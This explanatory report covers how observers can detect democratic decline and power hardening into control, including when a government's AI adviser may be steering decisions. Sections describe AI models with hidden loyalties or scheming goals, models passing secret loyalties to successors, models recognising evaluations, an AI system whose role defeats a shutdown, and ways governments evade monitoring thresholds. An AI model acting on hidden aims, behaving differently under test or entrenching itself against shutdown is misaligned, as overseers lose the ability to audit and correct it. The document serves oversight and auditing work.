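Working out whether an AI system is directing a change starts with a record of who suggested what. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that a reviewable record has to show what information a decision relied on, which rule or objective applied, and why that rule or objective fitted the facts. An AI system can produce a fluent account of all this, but growing evidence suggests that the reasoning a model displays may not be the reasoning that produced its answer, and nobody can find out by cross-examining the model.

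The record should include evidence that doesn't depend on the model's explanation: the full question, the documents supplied, any instructions from the government and the provider, the model's version, its recommendation, and what the official then did. The entries also have to be specific. Flock Safety requires police to enter a purpose for each search of its data, but officers have often entered purposes too vague for auditors to learn anything from them.

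Appointments deserve separate attention because some posts, such as head of procurement or chief auditor, carry authority over the AI itself. Suppose an AI adviser recommends candidates for 40 posts, half of which have that authority. Of its 20 candidates for those posts, 16 have publicly supported expanding its role, compared with eight of the 20 for the other posts. Self-interest could explain the difference, but people who apply to run AI procurement also probably like AI more than most. A better test is to compare the adviser's choices with the candidates it passed over on the same shortlists. If those candidates were equally qualified and more sceptical of AI, the applicant pool is a less likely explanation, though the pattern would still fit the company's interest as well as the system's.

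Dates help show whether an idea came from the leader or from the AI system advising them. A president who called for a bigger court years before using an AI system presumably didn't get the idea from it. If the call came only after the president started using the system, that is weaker evidence of where the idea came from, since a president who consults the system every morning will hear many ideas from it and think of others independently.

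### Comparing models on the same question

Records show what an adviser recommended, but not what a different adviser would have said. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that governments build public AI systems so that several models can run in parallel and auditors can compare their answers to identical questions. Their aim is to find disagreements between models and blind spots that the models share, but the same comparison could help auditors judge whether a particular system is directing the change.

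An auditor might prepare two versions of a memo proposing to close an expensive government unit. The costs, performance and legal position are identical, but in one version people run the unit and in the other the AI adviser does. If the adviser repeatedly defends the unit only when it is its own, the auditor can look for the source of the bias in four steps:

1. Run the adviser exactly as the ministry uses it.
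2. Remove the government's instructions. If the bias disappears, they caused it, which points to the leader.
3. Remove the provider's instructions too. If the bias disappears only now, the company is the likelier source.
4. Try the provider's previous version and a rival's model. If neither shows the bias, something in the training of the current version probably produced it.

The last result would narrow the search but not finish it, because a company might have trained the bias deliberately or it might have arisen by accident. If every model shows the bias, they may have learned it from similar training data, so agreement between models doesn't show that any of them is unbiased. The method also works only on advice that an auditor can reproduce. An adviser that influenced a minister through hundreds of small remarks over two years might answer every test memo without showing any bias.

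### Audits for hidden loyalties

A model with a hidden loyalty behaves normally until it has a chance to help the person or organisation it serves. Stix and colleagues use "scheming" for systems that covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals. The two kinds of system might behave identically even though their aims come from different sources, so an auditor who finds a hidden aim still has to trace its source through the training records.

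Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that AI systems that help build their successors could pass secret loyalties to them. Comparing versions would then not reveal the bias, because the old and new models would share it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective to test whether an audit could find it. They asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective to investigate. Three teams found it, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth team, which could only question the model, failed. This is a good argument for giving evaluators access to training data and model internals, but weaker evidence that they would find a loyalty in a far more capable system, particularly if someone had taken care to hide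 it.

### How far to trust a clean result

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and that reassurance will weaken as the models improve. METR gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and it was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

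The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. In one of its tests, a new model almost always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Evaluators can no longer assume that a model that behaves well in a test will behave the same way when used in a ministry, although a model that notices a test may still do so.

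A clean audit is stronger evidence when the audit detects more hidden aims. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI adviser has a hidden aim, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 90% of hidden aims, a clean result reduces that chance to about 1%. If it detects only 30%, the chance falls to about 7%. When models recognise tests, nobody knows which of these detection rates is closer to the truth.

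A positive finding is much stronger evidence than a negative one, especially if a second team can reproduce it. Current methods may therefore be able to show that a particular AI adviser has a hidden aim, but they can't show that it has none. An observer who waits for proof that an AI is directing the change before raising an alarm could wait until power has already hardened into control.

### The dispute over handing power to AI

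It would be easy to tell that an AI system was directing a change if people had openly transferred power to it, and in November 2026 leading figures in the industry argued about whether people should do so. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, it is irrational or even unethical not to let it. Supporters compare the handover to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

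Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

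Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had given the fullest argument in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay he presented as his own view, not the company's. Ball thinks many people in the field quietly expect human primacy to end. He argues that if human involvement only slows a company down, competition will push its managers to give up control, and across a whole economy the market may come to serve machines as much as people.

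Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", however efficient it might be. He accused his critics of confusing AI that runs the world with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it.

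None of the three main figures publicly defends government by AI, but their companies all sell products that automate more and more decisions. Amodei made the second point himself, complaining that rivals repeat slogans about AI being just a tool but build nothing different. Commercial rivalry probably sharpened the argument on all sides. Thezvi is more pessimistic. He argues that most companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. His post also covers Boaz Barak, who wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor other AI but accepts that the current path won't achieve this.

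Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear in principle, but people may be unable to remove a system that only completes tasks. Paying pensions is a task, yet in the invented republic it was enough to defeat the shutdown. Castro cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's related fear that people will stop understanding the financial and political systems they depend on.

A parliament that openly votes to give an AI system authority over hospital budgets could be giving up its power to change its mind, even though the vote is no evidence of a hidden plot. Popper thought no majority should be entitled to give up that power. Observers should record whether the authority expires unless parliament renews it, and whether the hospitals keep staff who could take the work back.

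## Combining the signals and deciding when to raise the alarm

An observer who follows courts, generals, electoral bodies and AI contracts will nearly always find something to worry about. To decide whether to raise the alarm, the observer has to combine these worries into a probability that power is hardening into control, then weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of staying quiet.

### What forecasting has achieved

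V-Dem researchers have tried to automate the first step. In *Varieties of Forecasts*, Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019) introduced Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART) and wrote that no public system did this job at the time. V-Dem sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. PART estimated the risk that each of 169 countries would drop at least one category within two years. The base rate for such a drop is about 4%.

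The PART project fed more than 400 variables, including V-Dem scores, national income, past coups and armed conflicts, into three models. One is a regression that shrinks the influence of variables that add little. The other two each combine many decision trees, which split countries into risk groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. PART takes the plain average of the three results to reduce the effect of each model's errors. Holopainen and Sarlin (2015), in *Toward robust early-warning models*, took a similar approach to financial crises, comparing many methods and then testing ways to combine them.

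To imitate real forecasting, the PART team trained the models on data from 1970 to 2009, used the 2010 data to forecast 2011 and 2012, then added a year and repeated the process. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* reports two accuracy scores for the combined model. The first is 0.85, which means that when one country later dropped a category and another did not, the model had rated the country that dropped as riskier 85% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50. The second is 0.45, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over strict and lenient alarm levels. Guessing from the base rate alone would score 0.04, so PART does about 11 times better on this measure, but on average more than half of its alarms would still be false.

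The percentage of correct forecasts would be misleading here, because a forecaster who never predicted a drop would be right 96% of the time. *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises* (Soltani, Springman and Wibbels, 2025) warns of the same problem in forecasting armed conflict. If no new conflict breaks out during the test period, a model that never predicts one looks excellent.

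PART has other limits as a warning of hardening. It groups a liberal democracy that slips one category, where voters may still be able to remove their government, with an autocracy that abolishes its last elections. V-Dem also cautions that the models are too complex to show which variables drive a prediction, so a high risk estimate doesn't identify which institution needs protecting.

PART is no longer current either. The latest forecasts on its website cover 2022 and 2023, as do those of its sister project, the Democratic Space Barometer, which forecast six areas separately, including elections and checks on the executive. In V-Dem's *2022-2023 Forecasts*, some countries have a high chance of both improvement and decline in the same area, which the creators interpret as a possible sign that the country is at a crossroads.

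A third project, Machine Learning for Peace's *Civic Space*, used AI each month to extract 20 types of event from news reports in 65 developing countries. It lost its funding in February 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled the programmes that paid for it, and its data end in November 2024. Soltani and colleagues had found that such monthly data, on events like declarations of martial law and censorship, improved forecasts of new conflicts. Research continues, and Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* presents models that forecast breakdowns monthly. But observers can't look up a current PART estimate, so they have to do a simpler version of the calculation by hand.

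### From one signal to two

Suppose a signal, such as a law packing the highest court, comes before 70% of declines but also occurs in 10% of countries where no decline follows. Suppose also that 40 out of 1,000 countries are heading for a decline. The signal appears in 28 of those 40 and in 96 of the other 960. Only 28 of the 124 countries with the signal, or 23%, are therefore heading for a decline.

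Odds make it easier to add further signals. A probability of 4% is the same as odds of 1 to 24. The observer multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the signal appears before a decline than otherwise:

odds after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the ratio is 70% divided by 10%, or 7, and the odds become 7 to 24. A second, independent signal of the same quality multiplies the odds by 7 again. If the second signal mostly repeats the first, it adds much less, and the table uses a ratio of 2 for that case. The absence of a signal is also evidence, with a ratio of 30% divided by 90%, or one third.

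| Evidence | Odds | Probability of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 24 | 4% |
| One signal | 7 to 24 | 23% |
| Two signals, the second mostly repeating the first | 14 to 24 | 37% |
| Two independent signals | 49 to 24 | 67% |
| One signal, while an independent one is absent | 7 to 72 | 9% |

Two signals are independent here if a false alarm in one does not make a false alarm in the other more likely. Signals from the same source usually aren't independent. If V-Dem's experts on a country have all become too pessimistic, the scores for its courts and its legislature will both be too low. Two logs that rely on the same newspaper story amount to one signal.

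Shared causes are harder to spot. Treating the Hungarian government's removals and constitutional amendments of 2026 as independent signals would have produced a very high risk estimate, but they all came from one intention, and much of it was repair. A government with a two-thirds majority can set off several signals at once, whatever its aims. Court packing and a purge of the police are probably more independent than two laws from the same parliament, and a failed shutdown drill at a ministry is more independent still.

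The starting probability matters as much as the signals. Panzano and Tomini found that 38% of recent declines, counting the smaller ones, had led to breakdown. If a signal with a ratio of 7 appeared in such a country, the probability of breakdown would rise to 81%. Hardening is rarer than breakdown, as Hungary's election showed, so its starting probability is lower than 38%, though nobody knows by how much. There is no known starting probability for hardening directed by an AI system. After two independent signals, each with a ratio of 7, an observer who had guessed one in 1,000 would estimate the probability at about 5%, and one who had guessed one in 25 would estimate it at 67%.

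The rates of 70% and 10% are illustrative too. An observer could estimate real ones by listing past cases of court packing and counting how many came before a breakdown, but would also need a list of countries where no breakdown occurred. Case studies of failed democracies omit those countries.

### When acting is worth the cost

A probability of 23% might justify sending observers but not imposing sanctions. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of responding to a false alarm, and B the loss that the response averts if the danger is real, minus the cost of the response. On average, responding gains

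pB − (1 − p)C

The expected net benefit of responding is positive when p, the probability that power is hardening into control, is greater than C/(B + C), where B is the net benefit of a justified response and C is the harm done by a false alarm. If C is a ninth of B, responding is worthwhile when p is above 10%.

The table applies this rule to three responses, with invented figures on a scale where the harm from hardening is 100. An inquiry means demanding documents, sending observers and publishing what they find. Pressure means lawsuits, mass protests or the suspension of aid and contracts. Emergency action means general strikes, broad sanctions or a mass refusal by officials to carry out orders.

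| Response | Cost of a false alarm (C) | Net loss averted (B) | Better than nothing if p is above | Best of the three if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 1 | 10 | 9% | 9% to 31% |
| Pressure | 10 | 30 | 25% | 31% to 75% |
| Emergency action | 40 | 40 | 50% | above 75% |

With these figures, an inquiry is the best response to a single signal, which puts the probability of hardening at 23%. Pressure is the best response to two signals, even if the second mostly repeats the first. In that case the probability is 37% and the average gain from pressure is about 5, compared with 67% and 17 if the signals are independent. At 67%, emergency action would also be better than doing nothing, but it would gain less than pressure because in one case out of three it would do great damage for no reason.

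The value of responding, B, shrinks as usable lead time runs out. If a delay halves the value of pressure from 30 to 15, the probability needed to justify using it rises from 25% to 40%, and two overlapping signals are no longer enough. Observers who wait for more certainty may find that the probability has risen but still falls short of the higher threshold.

The rule can also justify far too much pressure. If someone sets B at 10,000 because they believe hardening would last for centuries, pressure becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.1%, which would mean pressuring nearly every government in the world. This reasoning wrongly treats C as fixed. A country can recover from one unjustified boycott, but permanent campaigns against elected governments would themselves damage democracy. Before adopting a policy, it helps to work out how many alarms it would produce. An organisation that watched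 169 countries for two years, using one signal with the rates above, should expect about 21 alarms, five of them genuine.

The figures also depend on who is responding. A foreign government that raises a false alarm gets into a diplomatic quarrel, while a civil servant who refuses an order might lose their career. Each responder therefore needs a separate threshold, and it is better to set these thresholds before the crisis, when nobody yet knows which party will be in power.

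### Composite scores and tripwires

A composite score combines many indicators into one number. This averages out some of their errors and can reveal a series of small losses, none of which would set off a tripwire. But whoever builds the score has to decide how far strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, and that choice can change the result a lot.

A pilot index from 2026 scores 27 countries on their exposure to democratic backsliding that AI might amplify. It uses 117 indicators in five groups: economic inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, state capacity, and polarization. Denmark is the least exposed, with a score of 86.2, and China is the most exposed, with 28.6. New Zealand ranks tenth under an ordinary (arithmetic) average of the five group scores. It falls to 19th under a geometric average, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth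 root, because its polarization score is relatively weak.

For example, one hypothetical country scores 80 in four groups and 30 in the fifth, while another scores 68 in all five. The uneven country has the higher ordinary average, 70 to 68, but the lower geometric average, about 66 to 68, because a single low score reduces the geometric average more.

An index built for the removal test would take the lowest score within each route to removal and then the highest score among the routes, because neither average is quite right. An election removes a government only if the challenger can stand, the count is honest and the security forces accept the result. A free press can't compensate for a false count, so the election route should score only as high as its weakest step. Impeachment is a separate route, so a country whose elections no longer work may still be able to remove its president.

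The pilot index was not built for that purpose. Of its 117 indicators, 88 measure the health of democracy in general, so liberal democracies unsurprisingly fill its top ten places. By its own account, it treats AI as a tool and leaves out the risk of AI spreading through the executive branch. At best it could help an observer choose a starting probability.

The *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, is the plain average of the forecast probabilities of 39 events, such as a court blocking the certification of an election because of fraud claims. Forecasts can respond within hours, but the average gives every event the same weight. If the chance of blocked certification jumped from 2% to 80%, the index would rise by only two percentage points, the same as for an equal jump in the chance that the president's wealth would quadruple.

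The choice of events can also be disputed. One reader objected that left-wing academics had listed things they expected the current administration to do. Metaculus replied that the political scientists who chose the events had also harshly criticised the Biden administration. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* calls the selection a real weakness, especially for comparisons with earlier presidencies, but describes changes in the forecasts as more believable. The expected value of the index for 2027–2028 fell from 47% to 39% after late 2025, and a biased list of questions cannot easily explain that fall, because the list stayed the same.

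Some researchers reject composite scores. El-Hage, Jamal and Piaggio (2026), in *Tracking Tyranny in an Age of Democratic Backsliding*, describe the Human Rights Foundation's Tyranny Tracker, which classifies 179 countries and territories by judgement instead. Its most important threshold is whether courts have begun to approve serious abuses by the executive so predictably that the outcome is no longer in doubt. The tracker classes Singapore as a hybrid authoritarian regime on this basis, although the Economist Intelligence Unit has called it a flawed democracy.

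That threshold is close to what an observer needs to know, but it takes time to apply. If a fair court would side with the government in 70% of important cases, the government would win five in a row 17% of the time by chance, and ten in a row 3% of the time. Few constitutional courts decide ten such cases in a year. Crossing the threshold is a serious warning, but Orbán's defeat showed that it does not prove power has hardened.

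### Writing a tripwire that works

A tripwire saves time only if people agree that the event has happened when it does. The 39 Metaculus questions are a useful test of this because each has detailed criteria and someone has to rule on it. Bright Line Watch, which chose the questions, reports in *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) that 11 of 37 events had occurred by August 2026. Metaculus had annulled one question because its criteria misdescribed how the government approves mergers and required non-public information. It had also mistakenly ruled that federal troops had been deployed in three large cities, and had to withdraw the ruling and restart the question.

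Another question was whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign, presumably to detect a politicised officer corps. The answer became yes when Nancy Lacore, the admiral Hegseth had fired, registered as a candidate for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty. Her candidacy met the written criteria, but an officer running for office after losing her job is hardly evidence that the military is loyal to the president. A better question would have specified who the officer was campaigning for.

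Two AI forecasting systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, identified that Lacore's candidacy met the criteria while the human forecasters still put the chance at 7%. The systems were less reliable when the criteria left room for interpretation. In four other cases, one or both gave a high probability because they classified the event as having already happened, but Bright Line Watch found the evidence insufficient. The correlation between human and AI forecasts was 0.88 for 2027–2028 but only 0.30 for the period already under way, largely because the two groups differed on what had happened. AI systems could therefore search for events that might warrant an alarm, provided that people decide whether those events meet the criteria.

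Tripwires are most useful for acts that are unlikely but would probably succeed. In July 2026 the experts and forecasters put the chance that someone would block or remove a major party's nominee for statewide office that year at 5% or less. If it happened, the experts saw a 74% chance that the nominee would be missing from some ballots or that valid ballots would go uncounted. Responders would have little time to debate, so they need to agree on a lawsuit in advance. A losing candidate's refusal to concede is more likely but less dangerous. After adjustment for past pessimism, the experts' forecasts gave a 14% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede, and a 27% chance that the first such refusal would keep the winner out of office. The product of these two figures is about 4%.

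### Annual scores, surveys and event data

Annual expert scores are the slowest of the regular sources, but they allow comparisons between countries. Surveys during the year are faster. Bright Line Watch asks several hundred political scientists to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. Their average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025, more than a year before V-Dem published its scores for 2025. It reached a low of 53 in April and had recovered to 60 by July 2026.

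A single rating of this kind is more easily swayed by the current mood than answers to V-Dem's narrow questions are. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little compared the group's past forecasts of 69 harmful events with what happened. The experts gave these events an average probability of about 45%, but only 22% occurred. Those who rated American democracy lowest were the most pessimistic, and their forecasts were barely better than guessing. Specialists in American politics did better but were also too pessimistic.

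The forecasts become much more useful after taking the median across experts and then adjusting for past pessimism. Only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50% occurred, while 13 of the 16 with a median above 75% did. The adjustment lowers a forecast of 50% to 14% and one of 70% to 41%. Little measures error as the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so always guessing 50% scores 0.25. Individual experts scored 0.20, the median 0.17, and the adjusted median 0.10. The adjustment is based on the same 69 events used to calculate these scores, so it will probably help less with new ones.

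Event data show what happened and when. International IDEA's *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2026) describes monthly reports on 173 countries, which appear by the middle of the following month, so an event is reported about two to six weeks after it happens. Analysts include an event if it will very likely change the country's score in the organisation's annual indices. They also publish "to watch" reports on events that are very likely to have a significant effect within 12 months. Among these sources, those reports come closest to a current, worldwide early-warning service.

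The tracker leaves out events that merely continue the existing situation, so the tenth dismissal in a long purge might not appear. Analysts also add some events months later, under the month in which they happened. Anyone who tests the tracker on past cases has to find out when each report was published, or the tracker will seem faster than it was.

The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset is too slow for warnings, but it is a good place to look for the missing likelihood ratios. Version 7 contains 22,507 observations from 152 countries and records who acted, whom they targeted and whether the coders could confirm the event. The Democratic Erosion Consortium no longer limits the dataset to backsliding countries, so researchers can count false alarms. The number of entries is not a measure of decline, however. The previous version had 5,985, and most of the increase comes from coding Freedom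 House's reports for the first time.

| Source | Coverage | Wait after an event | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's annual scores | 179 countries | 3 to 14 months | Starting probability, later checks |
| Bright Line Watch's surveys | United States | Up to about 6 months | Changes in expert opinion |
| International IDEA's monthly reports | 173 countries | 2 to 6 weeks | Finding events outside the observer's own log |
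| Democratic Erosion Event Dataset | 152 countries | About 2 years | Estimating hit rates and false alarms |
| The observer's own log | One or a few countries | Days | Tripwires |

### A sample watch list

The list below is for a democracy whose government relies on an AI adviser. The thresholds are untested judgement calls, and each country would need to adapt them to its own laws. "Inquiry", "pressure" and "emergency action" mean the same as in the action rule.

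| Signal | Source | Updated | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker checks on the executive | V-Dem scores | Every March | Legislative and judicial constraints both fall, with intervals that do not overlap | Raise the starting probability and review the log weekly |
| Expert alarm | Survey of country specialists | Every 3 months | Adjusted median forecast above 50% for a listed event | Prepare the response to that event |
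| Court capture | Draft laws, official gazette | Daily | A bill adds seats or ends judges' terms early, and the government gains at once | Inquiry before the vote, pressure if the bill passes |
| Defied ruling | List of court deadlines | Daily | The government is 7 days late in obeying a final ruling of the highest court | Pressure |
| Electoral body loses independence | Draft laws, appointments | Daily | The governing party alone can choose a majority, or polling-station results will no longer be public | Pressure |
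| Excluded challenger | Rulings on candidates | Daily in the year before a vote | The leading challenger cannot stand | Immediate lawsuit, then pressure |
| Purge of the security forces | Log of dismissals and appointments | Weekly | The five-question rule gives "purge" | Inquiry, and the legislature delays confirming successors |
| Withheld results | Parties' copies of the tally sheets | Hourly after a vote | No polling-station results after 48 hours, or results that contradict most copies | Emergency action |
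| Dependence on the AI adviser | Shutdown drill | Every 6 months | Over 5% of payments fail, or no staff know the manual procedure | Stop further automation and rebuild the team |
| One model on both sides of a check | Tenders and contracts | Every 3 months | A ministry and its auditor or appeal court use the same model | One of them changes model |
| Protection against shutdown | Draft laws, contracts | Daily | No elected body can end the arrangement | Inquiry before signature, pressure if it goes ahead |

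A single row that crosses its threshold triggers the response beside it. If rows from two different areas, such as the courts and the police, cross their thresholds within a year, the response moves up one level, unless the same law or news story accounts for both. Withheld results need no second signal, because by then the probability is high and little time is left.

Most responses to the AI signals are modest repairs, because nobody knows how likely the danger is. If rebuilding a payments team has a downside of 0.1 on the scale used above and would prevent a loss of 10 in the worst case, it is worthwhile if that case has at least a 1% chance of happening. Rebuilding the team would also protect pensioners from an ordinary software failure.

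In the invented republic, the court bill in January of year four would have prompted an inquiry, and its adoption would have prompted pressure. The electoral authority got new leadership that spring, more than a year before hardening was complete. Both changes came from the same allies, so the observer should have treated the second as partly repeating the evidence from the first. A shutdown drill that autumn would have added more independent evidence, because its result would not have depended on the president's intentions.

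## How monitoring can be evaded, corrupted or ignored

The sample watch list triggers an alarm when a government is seven days late in obeying a final court ruling. A government that knew this could obey every ruling six days late. It could also stay just within the purge rule's limits by leaving an inspector general's post empty for 89 days and replacing 9% of its generals each year. An alarm that does go off achieves nothing if the observers have come to trust the people they are watching, or if nobody acts on the warning.

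### Small and lawful steps

*Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) describes elected leaders who remove the checks on their power by passing laws and amending constitutions. The public has learned from twentieth-century dictatorships to look for tanks in the streets and mass arrests, so these leaders avoid them. They pressure opponents in ways that could pass for bad luck. A critic loses a job, or a group has to leave its offices over a minor technical violation. Few courts treat such losses as breaches of rights, and a log of arrests and censorship would miss them.

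Some steps toward control also look like improvements. Erdoğan and Orbán each enlarged their country's constitutional court and gave it more kinds of cases to hear. In Hungary these included complaints from individuals, which were likely to flood the court, and a busier court needs more judges. Critics could not tell whether the government was adding judges to control the court or to help it handle the extra work. Poland's Law and Justice government defended its judicial reforms by saying that all of them copied laws from elsewhere in the EU. Even if that were true, it would prove little, because rules that are harmless in the countries they come from can be dangerous in combination. Scheppele had already argued in *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013) that governance checklists do not work.

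Huq and Ginsburg (2018), in *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, call the slow form of decline "constitutional retrogression". Elections, political freedoms and the rule of law all erode at the same time, so the loss in each can stay small. An index can miss a decline this slow. If a country's Electoral Democracy Index fell by 0.009 a year for 20 years, it would lose 0.18, nearly twice the total fall required for an ERT episode. But ERT would not record an episode, because no annual fall would exceed 0.01. A government can't control expert ratings precisely enough to plan this, but one that erodes democracy slowly might go unrecorded without intending to.

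Voters face the same difficulty in the model in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025). A government passes a reform that could allow later abuses, and citizens must decide whether to replace it without being sure of its intentions. Suppose nine out of ten governments that propose such a reform mean well. If voters can't tell them apart, they can be sure of removing the tenth only by removing the other nine too. Even in hindsight, Van Lit points out, researchers may be unable to tell that anyone made a covert attempt if it failed.

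Evasion can still leave traces in the timing and size of a government's actions. Across 40 court rulings, the time a government took to obey would normally vary, and a few delays would exceed the limit. If 25 of the delays were five or six days and none was longer, someone would probably be timing compliance to stay within the limit.

The best defence against small steps is to compare today's rules with those of a fixed earlier year, such as the one before the government took office. The European Commission took a similar approach to Poland in December 2017, in a statement quoted in Delano's *EU launches sanctions procedure against Poland*. The Commission counted more than 13 laws on the justice system in two years, with a "common pattern" of letting politicians interfere in how the courts were composed and run. It therefore didn't have to show that any one law did decisive harm by itself.

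The number of laws a government changes does not by itself show whether it is entrenching its power. tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac* reports that by November 2026 Péter Magyar's government in Hungary had changed more than 100 laws to restore judicial independence and fight corruption. Observers have to ask whether the changes, taken together, make the government easier or harder to remove.

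Any fixed list will also miss methods nobody has used before. Scheppele has since written in *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, that it would be surprising if all democracies failed through the same legal tricks. Observers could ask outside lawyers once a year to plan a takeover that would trigger none of the existing indicators, and then add an indicator that would detect the easiest plan.

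### What to publish and what to hold back

A government can use a published threshold to see how far it can go without triggering a warning. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tended to break down once a central bank relied on them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

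Publishing a warning indicator does no harm if a government can avoid triggering it only by behaving well. A government that releases every polling station's results within 48 hours just to stay off a list still gives voters the information they need. But the share of generals replaced in a year is only a rough sign of a purge, so a government can keep it low and still replace the few commanders who matter.

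Secrecy is most useful for hiding what an auditor will inspect. Suppose a ministry signs 200 contracts a year for AI services, ten of which contain clauses that make a system hard to switch off. An auditor has time to read only 20. If the auditor picks them at random and in secret, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is about two in three. If the ministry knows in advance which 20 the auditor will read, it can keep the clauses out of those and the chance drops to zero. Tests of AI systems need similar precautions, because a system may behave differently when it recognises a test.

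Keeping warning signs secret, however, lets an accused government claim that observers invented them afterwards, and its supporters have no way to check. Even people who favour strict enforcement see this danger. In *Hungary after Orbán?*, a paper for a Brussels think tank, Maurice (2026) urged the European Commission to set out in advance how it would judge reforms before releasing money to Hungary, partly to keep politics out of the decision.

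Observers can get most of the benefit of secrecy without asking for blind trust. They can publish the signals and the responses, and withhold only the samples and the dates of inspections. If they also need a secret threshold, they can put it in a document and publish the document's digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. When they release the document a year later, anyone can confirm that the threshold was set before the events. But secret thresholds should not trigger strikes or refusals of orders, because a civil servant who might lose a career by refusing an order should be able to read the rule that calls for refusal.

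### When the observers are persuaded too

Whoever gains power by persuasion may also persuade the people who are supposed to measure it, and wouldn't need to approach them one by one. Most of V-Dem's experts come from or live in the country they mainly rate, so they follow much the same news as everyone else there and may well use the same AI products. Persuasion could make these experts too lenient, whereas Little and Meng worried that they had become too harsh.

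When experts overrate a government they admire, V-Dem's statistical model might make the error worse. Suppose a country's courts really decline from 3 to 2 on V-Dem's scale. Two of the five experts lower their ratings, but the other three have come to admire the government and stay at 3. The model gives less weight to experts who move against the rest, so it could gradually come to treat the two accurate experts as unreliable.

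A survey could mislead even if everyone answered honestly. If 70% of citizens say the courts are independent, they may believe this because the government's AI adviser persuaded them. The result is good evidence of how many people the adviser has persuaded, but not of whether they could remove the adviser.

Event logs depend on what journalists consider worth reporting. If newsrooms regard a change to the electoral authority as routine, they may give it one paragraph or none. Using AI to extract events from the news, as Machine Learning for Peace did, adds another way for the log to be influenced. The risk is greatest if the same model also advises the government.

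Observers can be too generous even when AI plays no part. In *The International Liberal Foundations of Democratic Backsliding*, Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2023) studied 97 democracies between 1992 and 2021 and found that countries more integrated into the international economy and its organisations were more likely to backslide. They suggest this is partly because foreign governments expected integration to strengthen democracy eventually, so they interpreted small violations charitably and hesitated to impose sanctions. The evidence for this motive comes from a case study of Hungary, as the statistics show only the association.

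Pressure can corrupt a measure. The World Bank abandoned its *Doing Business* ranking in 2021 after investigators reported that staff had changed data on China and other countries under pressure from managers.

If the observers have been won over, their judgements should start to diverge from records that don't depend on judgement. For example, ratings of judicial independence that hold steady for three years need explaining if the government has meanwhile added six judges and ignored two rulings. An observatory could also ask its experts to rate the same past case every year, with the names removed. If the case scored 1.5 in one year and 2.2 three years later, the experts' standards would have changed.

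Four kinds of evidence are harder to influence by persuasion, though each has a weak point.

| Evidence | What persuasion cannot easily change | Weak point | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated legal texts | The wording and the date | Readers may accept that a harmful law is harmless | Compare with the rules of a fixed earlier year |
| Personnel records | Who held which post, and when | The government, or its AI adviser, keeps the records | Regular copies held elsewhere |
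| Vote tallies | The arithmetic | They don't show whether the strongest challenger could stand | Signed copies for every party |
| Coders in other countries | Their distance from the country's media and politics | They know less about the country and may use the same AI products | Compare them with coders inside the country |

When a government withholds a legal text, the omission is itself useful evidence. According to the European Commission's *Reasoned Proposal in Accordance with Article 7(1)* (2017), the Polish government published 21 of the Constitutional Tribunal's judgments in August 2016 but left out those of 9 March and 11 August, which had gone against the government's laws on the tribunal. Anyone with a list of the tribunal's rulings could see that two were missing without having to judge the government's motives.

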